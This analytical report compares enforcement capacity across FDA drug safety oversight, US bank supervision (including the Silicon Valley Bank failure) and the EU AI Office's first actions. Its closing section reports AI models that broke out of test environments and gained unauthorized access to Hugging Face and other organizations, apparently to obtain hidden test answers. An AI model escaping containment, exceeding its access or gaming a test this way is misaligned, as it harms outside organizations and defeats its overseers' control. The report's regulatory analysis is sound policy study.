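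The Institute of Medicine explains that the fee laws of 1992 and 1997 prohibited the FDA from spending the fees it collected on drug safety after approval. The 2002 law allowed some spending, but only on drugs approved in the previous two or three years. Between 1996 and 2004, the number of fee-funded posts for reviewing new drugs rose from 600 to 1,320, while the safety office grew from 52 people to 90. The number of fee-funded reviewers for each member of the safety office therefore rose from about 12 to about 15.

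The Institute of Medicine accepted deadlines in principle and objected more to the restrictions on how the FDA could spend the fee revenue. It preferred to fund safety work from ordinary taxes. New York's planned fee on frontier AI developers avoids that problem because it would pay for administering a law that includes incident reports.

Deadlines may also affect which drugs the FDA approves. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared new drugs that the agency approved in the two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. If reviewers rush to meet deadlines, the first group should have more safety problems later.

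| Later event | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New boxed warning | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stops selling at least one form or dose | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs are withdrawn or receive such warnings, so the true effect on withdrawals could be small or very large. Another explanation is that reviewers need longer for drugs with difficult safety questions, so more of those drugs reach the deadline. In that case, the link between deadlines and later safety problems would partly reflect riskier drugs rather than worse approval decisions.

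FDA officials challenged the study in the same journal, saying it had misclassified some drugs and that the agency's own data showed no significant difference. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and stood by the main conclusion. The study is reasonable evidence that deadlines can reduce drug safety, but it is too uncertain to establish by how much. According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and colleagues argued that the FDA could review drugs just as efficiently by relying more on staff and less on deadlines.

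### The powers Congress added in 2007

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of September 2007 filled much of the gap between persuading a company and withdrawing its drug.

The FDA can now require a company to study a serious risk after approval. For a drug already on sale, the agency must have new safety information. It must also find that side effect reports and its own searches of health records would not be enough to assess the risk. It can demand a clinical trial only if a study of existing patients would not answer the question. If the FDA had held this power after the VIGOR trial, it could probably have met these conditions and required a trial designed to measure heart attacks.

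The FDA can also order a new safety warning. Once it notifies a company, the company has 30 days to propose new wording or object. Discussions normally last no more than another 30 days, and the FDA then has 15 days to issue an order. This is much faster than the 22 months Vioxx took. But these deadlines apply only after the FDA decides the label should change, so the law does not shorten arguments inside the agency.

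For drugs with serious risks, the FDA can require a *risk evaluation and mitigation strategy*, a plan to keep the drug's benefits greater than its risks. The plan may consist of a leaflet for patients, but it may also allow only trained doctors to prescribe the drug, or require regular blood tests or enrollment in a patient registry. Such a plan could have restricted the high dose of Vioxx instead of only advising against long-term use.

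Companies that disobey can be fined up to $250,000 per violation at first, and up to $10 million in a single proceeding if violations continue. These fines are small compared with a successful drug's sales. The FDA left Rezulin, a diabetes drug, on sale for more than two years after Britain withdrew it. Graham understood that the drug had earned about $2 million a day, so the largest fine would have equaled about five days of sales.

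The law also removed the age limit on the drugs whose safety the FDA could monitor with fee money. Before the law passed, Loew (2007) told Congress that the drug industry supported an FDA proposal to spend about $150 million of fees over five years on safety, including 82 additional staff. The proposed staff increase was large compared with the 106 people in the safety office in 2005.

### New duties and too few people to track them

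Each study the FDA requires creates more work for its staff. They have to agree on a design, set a timetable, read annual progress reports and decide what to do when a company falls behind.

A second GAO review, in December 2015, found that the FDA's data on required studies and on the safety issues it was tracking were often incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. These faults delayed reports the FDA was legally required to publish and made it hard for managers to see which problems were still open. The 2006 review had found much the same weakness in the old safety office. By 2015, Congress had given the FDA the power to require studies, but the agency still could not reliably tell how many were on schedule.

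Many studies were late. Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues followed up on 614 studies that the FDA had required or companies had promised in 2009 and 2010. They reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2017 that, after five to six years, companies had completed a little over half and had not started about a fifth. That completion rate is higher than the 24% in GAO's first review, though the two figures measure different periods and kinds of study. Some delays were outside anyone's control, since it may be hard to recruit patients for a trial once doctors can prescribe the drug freely.

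Drug factory inspections are separate from side-effect monitoring, but both depend on the same scarce kind of public employee. The FDA paused most inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and a backlog built up. In late 2024, GAO reported that the agency was still inspecting fewer drug plants than before the pandemic, partly because experienced investigators kept leaving. The FDA had the legal right to enter these plants throughout this period.

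In March 2025, the US health department announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 full-time jobs. The department said the cuts would spare drug reviewers and inspectors and fall mainly on administrative work. Reviewers and inspectors rely on other people to arrange travel, maintain databases and handle documents, so sparing their jobs does not fully protect their work.

Late 2026 is too soon to judge the effect on patients. Major safety events typically come about four years after approval, so many problems with drugs approved in 2025 would not emerge until 2029 or later. Counting new warnings could also mislead, because a smaller staff may find fewer of the harms that occur. A loss of capacity would show up sooner in the time between a safety signal and a decision, the share of required studies on schedule and the number of overdue inspections, provided the FDA still has enough staff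 to keep those records accurately.

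## How thin capacity shaped bank enforcement

The FDA's staff, legal powers and managers all changed over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much harm the staff shortage did by itself. Banking offers a cleaner test because in 1983 one group of American supervisors lost most of its staff within months, for reasons unrelated to the banks, while the rules stayed the same.

### The office that moved to Dallas

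The banks were savings and loan associations (S&Ls), which took deposits and lent mostly for homes. Twelve regional offices supervised them. The office for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas was in Little Rock, Arkansas. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, and it moved to Dallas after a powerful Arkansas senator died. The main official reason for the move was that Dallas was easier to reach by air.

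*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division, including the chief, resigned rather than move in September 1983. Most of the other 11 were clerks or junior assistants. The only two remaining field supervisors divided almost 500 S&Ls between them. In the later years of the S&L crisis, three S&Ls per supervisor was considered the normal maximum.

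The examiners, who checked the S&Ls' books but did not judge their risks, worked for a separate federal body, and their numbers fell less. Even so, examinations per S&L fell by 28%, and most of the remaining ones took part of a day instead of several days. Close supervision did not return for about two years, partly because the White House budget office ordered staff cuts at the end of 1983.

Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered S&Ls in the district with those in the rest of the country, which followed the same federal rules. They measured the share of assets in commercial property loans, land and construction loans, and subsidiaries that could develop property. Congress had only recently opened these riskier businesses to S&Ls. If $R$ is that share, the effect of the move is

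$$(R_{\text{after}}-R_{\text{before}})_{\text{district}}-(R_{\text{after}}-R_{\text{before}})_{\text{elsewhere}}.$$

The subtraction removes national trends and any fixed difference between the two groups. It gives the right answer only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the move. Risky lending in the two groups had followed parallel paths in the year before the move.

The move raised the risky share by an average of 3.5 to 5 percentage points, and by more than 7 points by the end of 1985. S&Ls at the time had capital of only about 3.5% of assets, so losing half the money in those 7 points would have used up a typical S&L's capital. The district's S&Ls also grew 15% to 21% more than the others.

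The unsupervised savings and loans (S&Ls) reported capital ratios that rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points, because they made heavier use of accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1 point relative to S&Ls elsewhere. Anyone who relied on the reported ratios would have thought the unsupervised S&Ls were getting safer.

Falling oil prices do not seem to explain the increase in risk-taking, even though Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. S&Ls in Arkansas also took more risk than those in neighboring Missouri, and oil mattered little in either state. Commercial banks in the same district, which answered to other supervisors, showed no such increase, even when Kandrac and Schlusche looked only at banks that closely resembled the S&Ls.

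In early 1986, the other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Examinations that year more than tripled from 1985, and enforcement actions rose by 76%. Staff also made more than 500 criminal referrals. The extra risk-taking stopped growing, although the visiting staff had no prior knowledge of the S&Ls they were examining.

To estimate how many S&Ls failed because of the move, Kandrac and Schlusche worked out from other districts how much each kind of risk raised the odds of failure. The extra risk in the Dallas district came to 30% higher odds. Outside the district, 26% of S&Ls failed, so the chance of failure rises to about 31%:

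$$\frac{0.26}{0.74}\times 1.3\approx 0.46,\qquad \frac{0.46}{1+0.46}\approx 0.31.$$

This amounted to an estimated 24 extra failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. The estimate is rough. It equals about 5% of all the S&Ls in the district, so it seems to assume that state-chartered S&Ls, which the comparison left out, behaved like the federal ones.

Failures in the district also cost more, by about 30% of the failed S&L's assets, partly because of delay. The odds that a failed S&L had been below the minimum capital requirement a year before it failed were about three times as high there as elsewhere. The published version of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), reaches the same main conclusions.

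This is strong evidence that supervision restrains banks, but it comes from a case where supervision almost disappeared just after the banks gained new freedoms. Losing a tenth or a third of the staff could have a much smaller effect, which need not be proportional to the size of the cut.

### What extra hours of supervision achieve

The effects of smaller differences in supervisory attention are harder to study, because supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble. A simple comparison of banks could make supervision look like the cause of the trouble.

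Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, got around this by using the fact that the Federal Reserve gives extra supervisory attention to the largest banks in each of its 12 districts. A bank that ranks near the top in one district therefore gets more supervision than a similar bank in a district with bigger ones. The more closely supervised banks held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. Shareholders may still have been worse off, because Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) found that the lower risk came with lower stock returns. According to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, the benefits of supervision are larger in downturns than in normal times.

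*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) estimates how much supervisors' time reduces bank distress. It uses records of the hours that Federal Reserve supervisors spent on each banking group, and focuses on changes in hours that did not come from the group's own condition, such as when other banks in the district needed more time. It defines severe stress as failure or one of the two worst supervisory ratings. On average, a bank had a 5.3% chance of severe stress in the following year. Doubling the hours spent on a bank cut its chance of severe stress by 2.3 percentage points, and by 8 points if it already had one of those two ratings.

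The study also shows that small banks get less supervision when staff are short. The Fed increased its supervisory staff by roughly 50% after the 2008 financial crisis, but it also shifted attention toward large banks, and the share of hours spent on smaller ones fell by about half. Risk fell at the large banks but rose by more at the small ones. Eisenbach (2016) found that when banks in distress need more attention, supervisors likewise take the hours from small banks rather than large ones. Prioritizing large banks can be sensible, since their failure does more damage.

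Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that if the Fed had entered 2007 with its 2014 staff, bank distress during and just after the crisis would have been about 10% lower, a useful but modest reduction.

These studies rely mostly on confidential data, so most people who can do them work for banking agencies. Tarullo concludes that supervision has made banks safer overall, but doubts that it is effective enough to deal with serious weaknesses at banks that obey the rules. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was one of those banks.

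### Silicon Valley Bank's growth and its supervisors

SVB served technology start-ups and their investors, who kept large balances there. At the end of 2022, 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry.

The bank put much of this money into long-term, government-backed bonds with an average duration of 6.2 years, so a one-point rise in interest rates would cut their value by roughly 6%. Rates rose steeply in 2022. Tarullo notes that SVB reported $15 billion of equity at the end of that year, but that the figure was about minus $3 billion at market prices.

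On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and planned to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10. California's bank regulator closed it that day.

The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review describes how supervision fell behind. SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, but the hours that supervisors scheduled for it fell by more than 40% from 2017 to 2020, partly because of the pandemic. Across the whole system, banks' assets grew by 37% from 2016 to 2022 while the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3%. Staff per dollar of bank assets therefore fell by

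$$1-\frac{0.97}{1.37}\approx 29\%,$$

without adjusting for inflation.

The Fed supervised banks with less than $100 billion in assets much more lightly than larger ones. When SVB crossed that line in early 2021, the San Francisco Fed replaced a team of about 8 people with a new one, planned at 20. Nobody had prepared the handover, and the San Francisco Fed requested the extra staff in March, after the bank had changed category. Fed officials in Washington approved them in June. Meanwhile, the old team finished its annual ratings of the bank, which were satisfactory, and the new team needed months to form its own view. In December 2022, the new team had 15 full-time members, according to the Federal Reserve.

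| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | Rate SVB satisfactory overall every year, and its liquidity strong |
| November 2021 | Issue six findings on liquidity; consider a poor governance rating but decide they lack support for it |
| May 2022 | Issue three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| July 2022 | Accept that SVB's failure of its own liquidity stress test is an "operational" shortfall |
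| August 2022 | Downgrade SVB for the first time since at least 2017; begin planning a memorandum of understanding |
| November 2022 | Issue a finding on SVB's interest rate models |
| December 2022 | Warn senior officials that liquidity is the bank's greatest exposure in a recession |
| February 2023 | Name SVB in a briefing to the Fed's Board as a firm with significant risks |
| March 10, 2023 | SVB fails with the memorandum still in draft |

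### Did supervisors see the problem?

SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The common view that supervisors saw the problem but did not force a remedy is based mainly on this number.

The list of findings supports only part of that view. Twelve of the 31 findings were urgent. At least a dozen concerned computer systems and data security, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest rates. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed interest rate risk, but until November 2022 they gave only nonbinding advice. The liquidity findings, which covered SVB's stress tests, emergency funding plan and assumptions about different kinds of depositors, addressed the danger more directly. In those findings, examiners asked for better plans and models but did not tell the bank to hold fewer long-term bonds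 or rely less on uninsured deposits.

Supervisors therefore saw that SVB was badly run but were slow to make it improve, and they did not realize how close it was to insolvency. Tarullo finds no sign in the published documents that they understood how severe the interest rate risk was, even as rates rose. In April 2022, SVB responded to a breach of its own interest rate limit by changing the assumptions in its model, and Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning.

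A faster memorandum probably would not have saved the bank either. The draft covered the board, risk management, technology, suppliers and audit, as well as liquidity management. By the time supervisors began work on it, SVB's bonds had lost much of their value, and selling them would have made the losses visible. Supervisors would have had to address the bonds before interest rates rose, when SVB was very profitable and had no losses to show.

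### Why supervisors did not act sooner

A shortage of staff better explains why the Fed was late to start on SVB than why it was slow to finish. Until 2021 SVB had a small supervisory team, and its examiners generally came from a pool that worked on small and regional banks. The Fed's inspector general also blamed the handover, finding that the Fed was late in staffing the new team, according to Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB’s Interest Rate Risk*. But supervisory hours rose dramatically in 2022, the same year that supervisors spent months on a memorandum they did not finish.

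In its own review, the Fed put much of the blame on weaker rules. A 2018 law and the Fed's 2019 rules exempted SVB from several requirements for large banks, and long transition periods delayed others. The Fed would not have stress-tested SVB until 2024. Under the old liquidity rule, SVB would have been about 9% short of the safe assets it needed in December 2022, and about 17% short in February 2023. Under the old capital rule, its reported capital would have been $1.9 billion lower. That is small compared with the $18 billion difference between its reported equity and its equity at market prices, so the liquidity rule would probably have mattered more.

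The review adds that supervisors felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting, although no formal policy required this. In 2021 staff told SVB to expect a memorandum on its technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The inspector general's report, as the law firm Davis Polk reads it, is more critical of the supervisors themselves than the review is, and does not blame a less assertive culture. It blames the looser rules only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

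The need for agreement slowed decisions too. The San Francisco Fed had the authority to change SVB's ratings but sought consent from the Board's staff in Washington. San Francisco's supervisors had a reason to defer because the same staff graded their work, rating San Francisco's programs "strong" or "effective" every year from 2018 to 2022. In late 2021 the new team considered a downgrade, but the officials involved were reluctant to overturn a satisfactory rating only a few months old. The memorandum then had to pass through San Francisco, two parts of the Board's staff and the California regulator.

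*Failure of SVB Oversight* (Rosengren and Comati, 2026) argues that the trouble at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) began long before the bank failed. In 2009, when SVB had $12.8 billion in assets, it depended on large, uninsured business deposits. By 2012 securities made up 55% of its assets, and for the ten years before it failed its share of uninsured deposits was close to the 99th percentile for regional banks. The paper argues that American supervisors act when a bank loses money rather than when it takes the risk, and that they pay too much attention to process. It lists several missed chances to intervene, including June 2021, when the Fed approved SVB's purchase of another bank that relied on uninsured deposits. The Fed could have made approval depend on a thorough liquidity stress test.

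Their account fits the list of findings well, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. Many of the banks with the highest shares of uninsured deposits in 2022 still ranked near the top in 2025, so a high share alone does not predict failure. By 2025 no bank combined that weakness with SVB's exposure to long-term bonds. A supervisor who had acted against every unusual bank since 2009 would have restricted many that survived.

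The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a separate agency from the Fed, supervised Signature Bank and First Republic, which also failed in spring 2023. Tarullo reports that FDIC supervisors were also slow to act on problems they had identified, and the Fed's internal arrangements cannot explain their delays. Supervisory delays also continued under agency leaders from both parties, which makes it harder to blame one official's policy.

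Better evidence would come from supervisory records at many banks, including those that survived:

| Main cause | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Too few staff | Under the same rules, teams with more hours act sooner |
| Weaker rules | After 2018, delays grow most at the banks whose requirements fell |
| Need for consensus | Front-line supervisors propose action early, then wait for others to agree |
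| Attention to process | Even well-staffed teams issue many findings on procedures and few on the size of a bank's risks |

The published reviews contain little about who proposed what and who objected, so they cannot settle the question of consensus. On present evidence, thin staffing probably delayed the discovery of SVB's weaknesses, and the demand for more proof and wider agreement probably delayed the response. But examiners missed the interest rate risk in annual examinations mainly because of poor judgment, and more examiners with the same training and instructions might have missed it too.

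Politics can also discourage early action. Tarullo points out that hardly anyone campaigns for stricter supervision while the economy is doing well. In January 2006, US banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain risky commercial property lending. Members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many with large losses on such loans.

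### Staff cuts and a higher bar for findings

In October 2025, the Fed announced a plan to cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30%, though this does not mean 30% fewer hours at each bank. The OCC, which supervises national banks, was also losing jobs that year. The Fed's new operating principles, which Guynn and Williams set out, allow findings on safety grounds only for weaknesses that have caused, or are likely enough to cause, significant financial harm.

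Both sides can cite SVB. Supporters of the new principles can point to the long list of findings on technology and procedures at a bank that was about to fail because of its bonds and deposits. The principles would probably have turned many of those findings into nonbinding observations, leaving examiners more time for the main risks. Banks also argue that supervisors' wide discretion conflicts with administrative law.

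The main argument against the change is that examiners may be unable to prove a risk until it is hard to fix. In 2021 interest rates were very low and SVB was profitable. An examiner who wanted it to hold fewer long-term bonds would have had to show a significant probability of serious harm from a rise in rates that had not begun. By late 2022 the harm was easy to show, but the bank had few good options left. The Fed's review found that a higher burden of proof had already slowed supervisors before SVB failed, and the new principles make a demanding standard official policy.

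The limits on comparing banks with one another are harder to judge. Supervisors delayed a stronger message to SVB partly because they were waiting for a comparison planned for 2023, which then found further faults in the bank's stress tests. A rule that discourages these comparisons could remove an excuse for delay, but it could also make outliers harder to find.

The evidence on staffing gives some reason to expect more risk after the cuts, particularly at smaller banks, which lose attention first when supervisors are busy. It does not show how much more, because Eisenbach and colleagues measured hours spent on particular banks, while the Fed is cutting central staff, some of whom took part in the slow approvals at SVB. Decisions could even become faster if the cuts removed a layer of review and left the bank teams intact, but the teams would be more likely to miss a risk like SVB's if they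 lost specialist help.

Stricter rules could make up for some of the lost supervision. Tarullo notes that a capital proposal from March 2026, though friendlier to banks overall, would change the provision that let SVB leave losses on some of its bonds out of its regulatory capital. That would reduce the need for examiners to find such losses. But the old version of the rule covered only bonds classed as available for sale, and about 80% of SVB's securities were classed as held to maturity when it failed.

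## The first enforcement steps of the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has a much shorter record to study than Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, who left years of ratings and findings, because it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026. By early December, it was publicly known to have used only one formal power, the power to demand information. Its most important case so far concerns OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into other organizations during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers testing.

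### From a letter to a recall

Article 91 of the Act lets the Office send a *request for information*, a formal demand for documents or answers. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request or gives an incomplete or misleading reply.

Christoph explains that Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model when the information from the provider is insufficient, or when the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, formally alerts it to a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Office can request access to the weights, the servers that run the model and anything else the provider's own employees can use, as long as the access suits the purpose of the evaluation. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which stops the company from watching tests run on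 its own machines.

Under Article 93, the Office can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider may instead offer commitments during a "structured dialogue", and the Commission can make these legally binding. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it must find that there is an urgent risk of serious damage and, on a first look at the evidence, that the provider broke the law.

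Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to providers with turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion. The FDA's $10 million cap does not rise with a company's turnover.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must open proceedings and send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider gets at least 21 days to answer, in up to 50 pages plus annexes, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's file. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each new request or other investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. A slow office would rarely miss the deadline, but the model might no longer be in use by the time it imposes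 a fine.

The Office can use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act before it opens proceedings, so it doesn't need a "formal investigation" of OpenAI or Anthropic to examine their models. Such an investigation would be a step toward a possible fine.

The law sets no staffing for any of these steps, but the procedure gives a fair idea of the work:

| Step | What the Office needs first | Who does the work |
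|---|---|---|
| Request for information | A legal purpose and precise questions | Lawyers to draft it; technical staff to find the gaps in the reply |
| Evaluation | Insufficient information, or an alert from the Scientific Panel | Evaluation engineers, security specialists and possibly outside experts |
| Interim order | An urgent risk and an apparent infringement | The same people, working very quickly |
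| Lasting measures | Evidence of noncompliance or a serious systemic risk | Engineers to specify and test the remedy; a case lead to negotiate it |
| Fine | Proof of an infringement that can survive in court | Lawyers, technical witnesses, and staff to prepare the file and remove trade secrets |

The staff time needed rises steeply after the first row. If five evaluators need 20 working days to test a model for one danger, as in the earlier estimate, testing it for four dangers takes 400 person-days, or nearly two years of one person's time. The Office's safety unit, with roughly 40 people, could manage a few such evaluations a year alongside its other work.

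Outside experts could add capacity, and the Commission can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months when judging whether that expert is independent. This is sensible, but it may count against people who have recently tested frontier models for their developers.

A provider that put a model on the market before August 2, 2025 generally has until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. A model as old as GPT-4o would still be in this grace period.

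### How the Office learned of the break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web reported that the models were trying to get the hidden answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations, also during testing.

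OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Office about the incidents before the news became public, a Commission official said on July 31, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology firms, complained that Europe had responded to the first break-in with "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. But the Office was already in contact with the companies, and it had no power to compel answers until August 2.

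The early notice counts in favor of the reporting system, but it also shows how much the Office depends on the companies. The Office had no way of its own to detect an escape, and a company can report only the incidents it has found.

On the day its powers began, the Office opened three channels that do not rely on the companies' management. People and businesses can complain about AI products that the Office supervises, people who work with providers can report violations securely, and firms that build on another company's model can report its provider. The European Commission promises to keep this information confidential. For an escape during testing, the whistleblower channel is probably the most useful, because few people outside the company would know about it. The channels are a poor substitute for an incident database because all three take reports of alleged violations of the law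 rather than of harm, and a patient who received dangerous advice may not know whether anyone broke a rule.

### The requests of August and October

The Office sent its first requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The date of August 29 given in some accounts cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had both reported the requests by August 26.

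More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests. Borak says the questions covered safety, security and how companies train their models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays Euractiv's reporting, says the requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright and only selected developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety. Mätzler describes a general request with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, which helps to reconcile the two accounts.

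In its first round of safety questions, the Office asked how companies protect models from theft, what access outside evaluators get, what companies do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office also asked whether models are tested in environments they cannot break out of.

Christoph had argued in May that questioning every company that signed the Code of Practice would make supervision routine, whereas waiting for a failure would show that the Office meant to react. The August round was closer to routine supervision, but it left out some developers because, Virkkunen said, the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the Office prefers to start with such "technical compliance dialogues". They may get answers faster than a formal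 request, but outsiders can't tell what the Office asked or whether the company answered fully.

The second round came in October, when the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the break-ins. Both companies had already given it documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes.

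Neither account gives the Office's reasons, but its questions suggest what the documents lacked. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. A company could report one incident accurately without answering any of these questions. The request for all instances is probably the most valuable, because it makes an omission punishable. Before it, a company that disclosed one escape but not another might have complied with a voluntary arrangement.

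The Scientific Panel contributed questions to these requests after a special meeting on October 9, where its members warned that leading developers were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents might be going unreported. Their help came ten weeks after the Commission confirmed it knew about the break-ins. The panel was new, which may explain part of the delay. The Commission had appointed its members only in June, and on November 23 they were still defining the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control.

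On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. As of December 6, both companies had replied to the Commission, and a spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not announced a formal investigation or any finding that either company broke the law.

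### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity, and that it would be a stretch to say that an agent's escape meant the company had put it into service. On this reading, the exemption depends on when the incident happened, regardless of the damage it did.

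An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but said that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The break-in at Hugging Face affected some of its customers in the EU. Under the Commission's reading, enforcement against Anthropic would depend on whether any of the three organizations or their customers were in the EU, which helps to explain why the Office asked.

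The Commission may also be able to act without arguing that an escaped model had entered the market. Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The infringement would then be the company's inadequate precautions. Both companies signed the Code of Practice, which requires their risk frameworks to take account of models in development. The companies could reply that the Code is only one way to comply with the Act and cannot extend it to activities that the Act exempts.

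A third argument relies on a limit to the exemption. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, which deals with medical AI, explains that testing in real-world conditions can fall within the Act. A model that breaks into a working company is acting in real-world conditions, but neither developer had planned a real-world test, so a court might find that the rule was not meant for such cases.

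OpenAI would find it much harder to rely on an exemption for activity before release if a model was already on sale in the EU when it escaped. Euronews describes the models as not yet on the EU market, but The Next Web identifies one of OpenAI's two models as Sol, the company's flagship.

Any fine would also face a timing problem, because the incidents happened before the Commission gained the power to impose penalties on August 2, 2026. The duties already applied, but the companies would surely object to being fined for conduct that predated that power. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that poor precautions had continued after that date, or that a reply to its October requests was misleading.

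Based on the wording as both sides describe it, Scannell has the better argument about the escapes. The risk-assessment argument looks more promising for the Commission, because it concerns duties a company already has if it sells other advanced models in the EU. No court has ruled on either argument. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as the law's first test.

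### Risks that begin before release

If Scannell is right, the Office could have no authority over a model during the months when its developer knows least about it. Most of the methods drug regulators use after approval would not help either, because an unreleased model has no customers. The victims of these break-ins were not users of the models. Hugging Face's co-founder initially guessed that a leading AI lab might be behind the attack because it was so sophisticated, but a smaller organization might not have suspected one.

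The exemption would also limit the Office's fastest power, the interim order, which the Commission can issue only if it finds an apparent infringement. If nothing that happens in testing can be an infringement, even a serious escape would not by itself justify an order to keep the model off the market. The Office would have to find another breach or wait until the model was released.

A broad exemption could also affect how companies behave. A developer can use an unreleased model for its own programming and research for months, and it stays outside the Act for as long as it describes this use as testing. The exemption has a good purpose, since researchers could hardly study dangerous behavior if every failed experiment risked a fine, but that reason is strongest for experiments that stay inside the laboratory.

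The Commission's broader reading applies only after a model has escaped and caused damage in the EU, so it would not give the Office early warning. To prevent an escape, the Office would need information about unreleased models and their containment while the company is still testing them. It has begun to use Article 91 to request information about containment, and both companies have answered. The legal problem becomes serious only if the Office wants to order changes or impose a fine.

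Other laws still apply during testing. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says the case has no merit. The US Federal Trade Commission has reportedly demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies, as Bot Mutiny also notes. Such cases can punish a company or compensate a victim, but they start after the harm. California's frontier AI law covers internal use more directly, but the break-ins would probably not count as a reportable loss of control under it because no account mentions a death or injury.

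### The pace under the Digital Services Act

The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission enforces it directly, as it does the rules for general-purpose models.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Duties began | August 2023 for the first large platforms | August 2025 |
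| Commission could enforce them | From the start | August 2026 |
| First formal proceedings | Within months, against X | Possible in December 2026 or January 2027 |
| Fines in the first year of enforcement | None | None by early December 2026 |
| Maximum fine, share of turnover | 6% | 3% |

The AI Office is moving at a similar pace, counting from the day its powers began. It sent its first requests after 22 days, and proceedings in December or January would come four to six months after the start. It looks slower if the count starts when the duties took effect, because companies would by then have been subject to them for well over a year. The Office spent the first year of the duties in informal contact with providers, which should have given it an early idea of what to ask.

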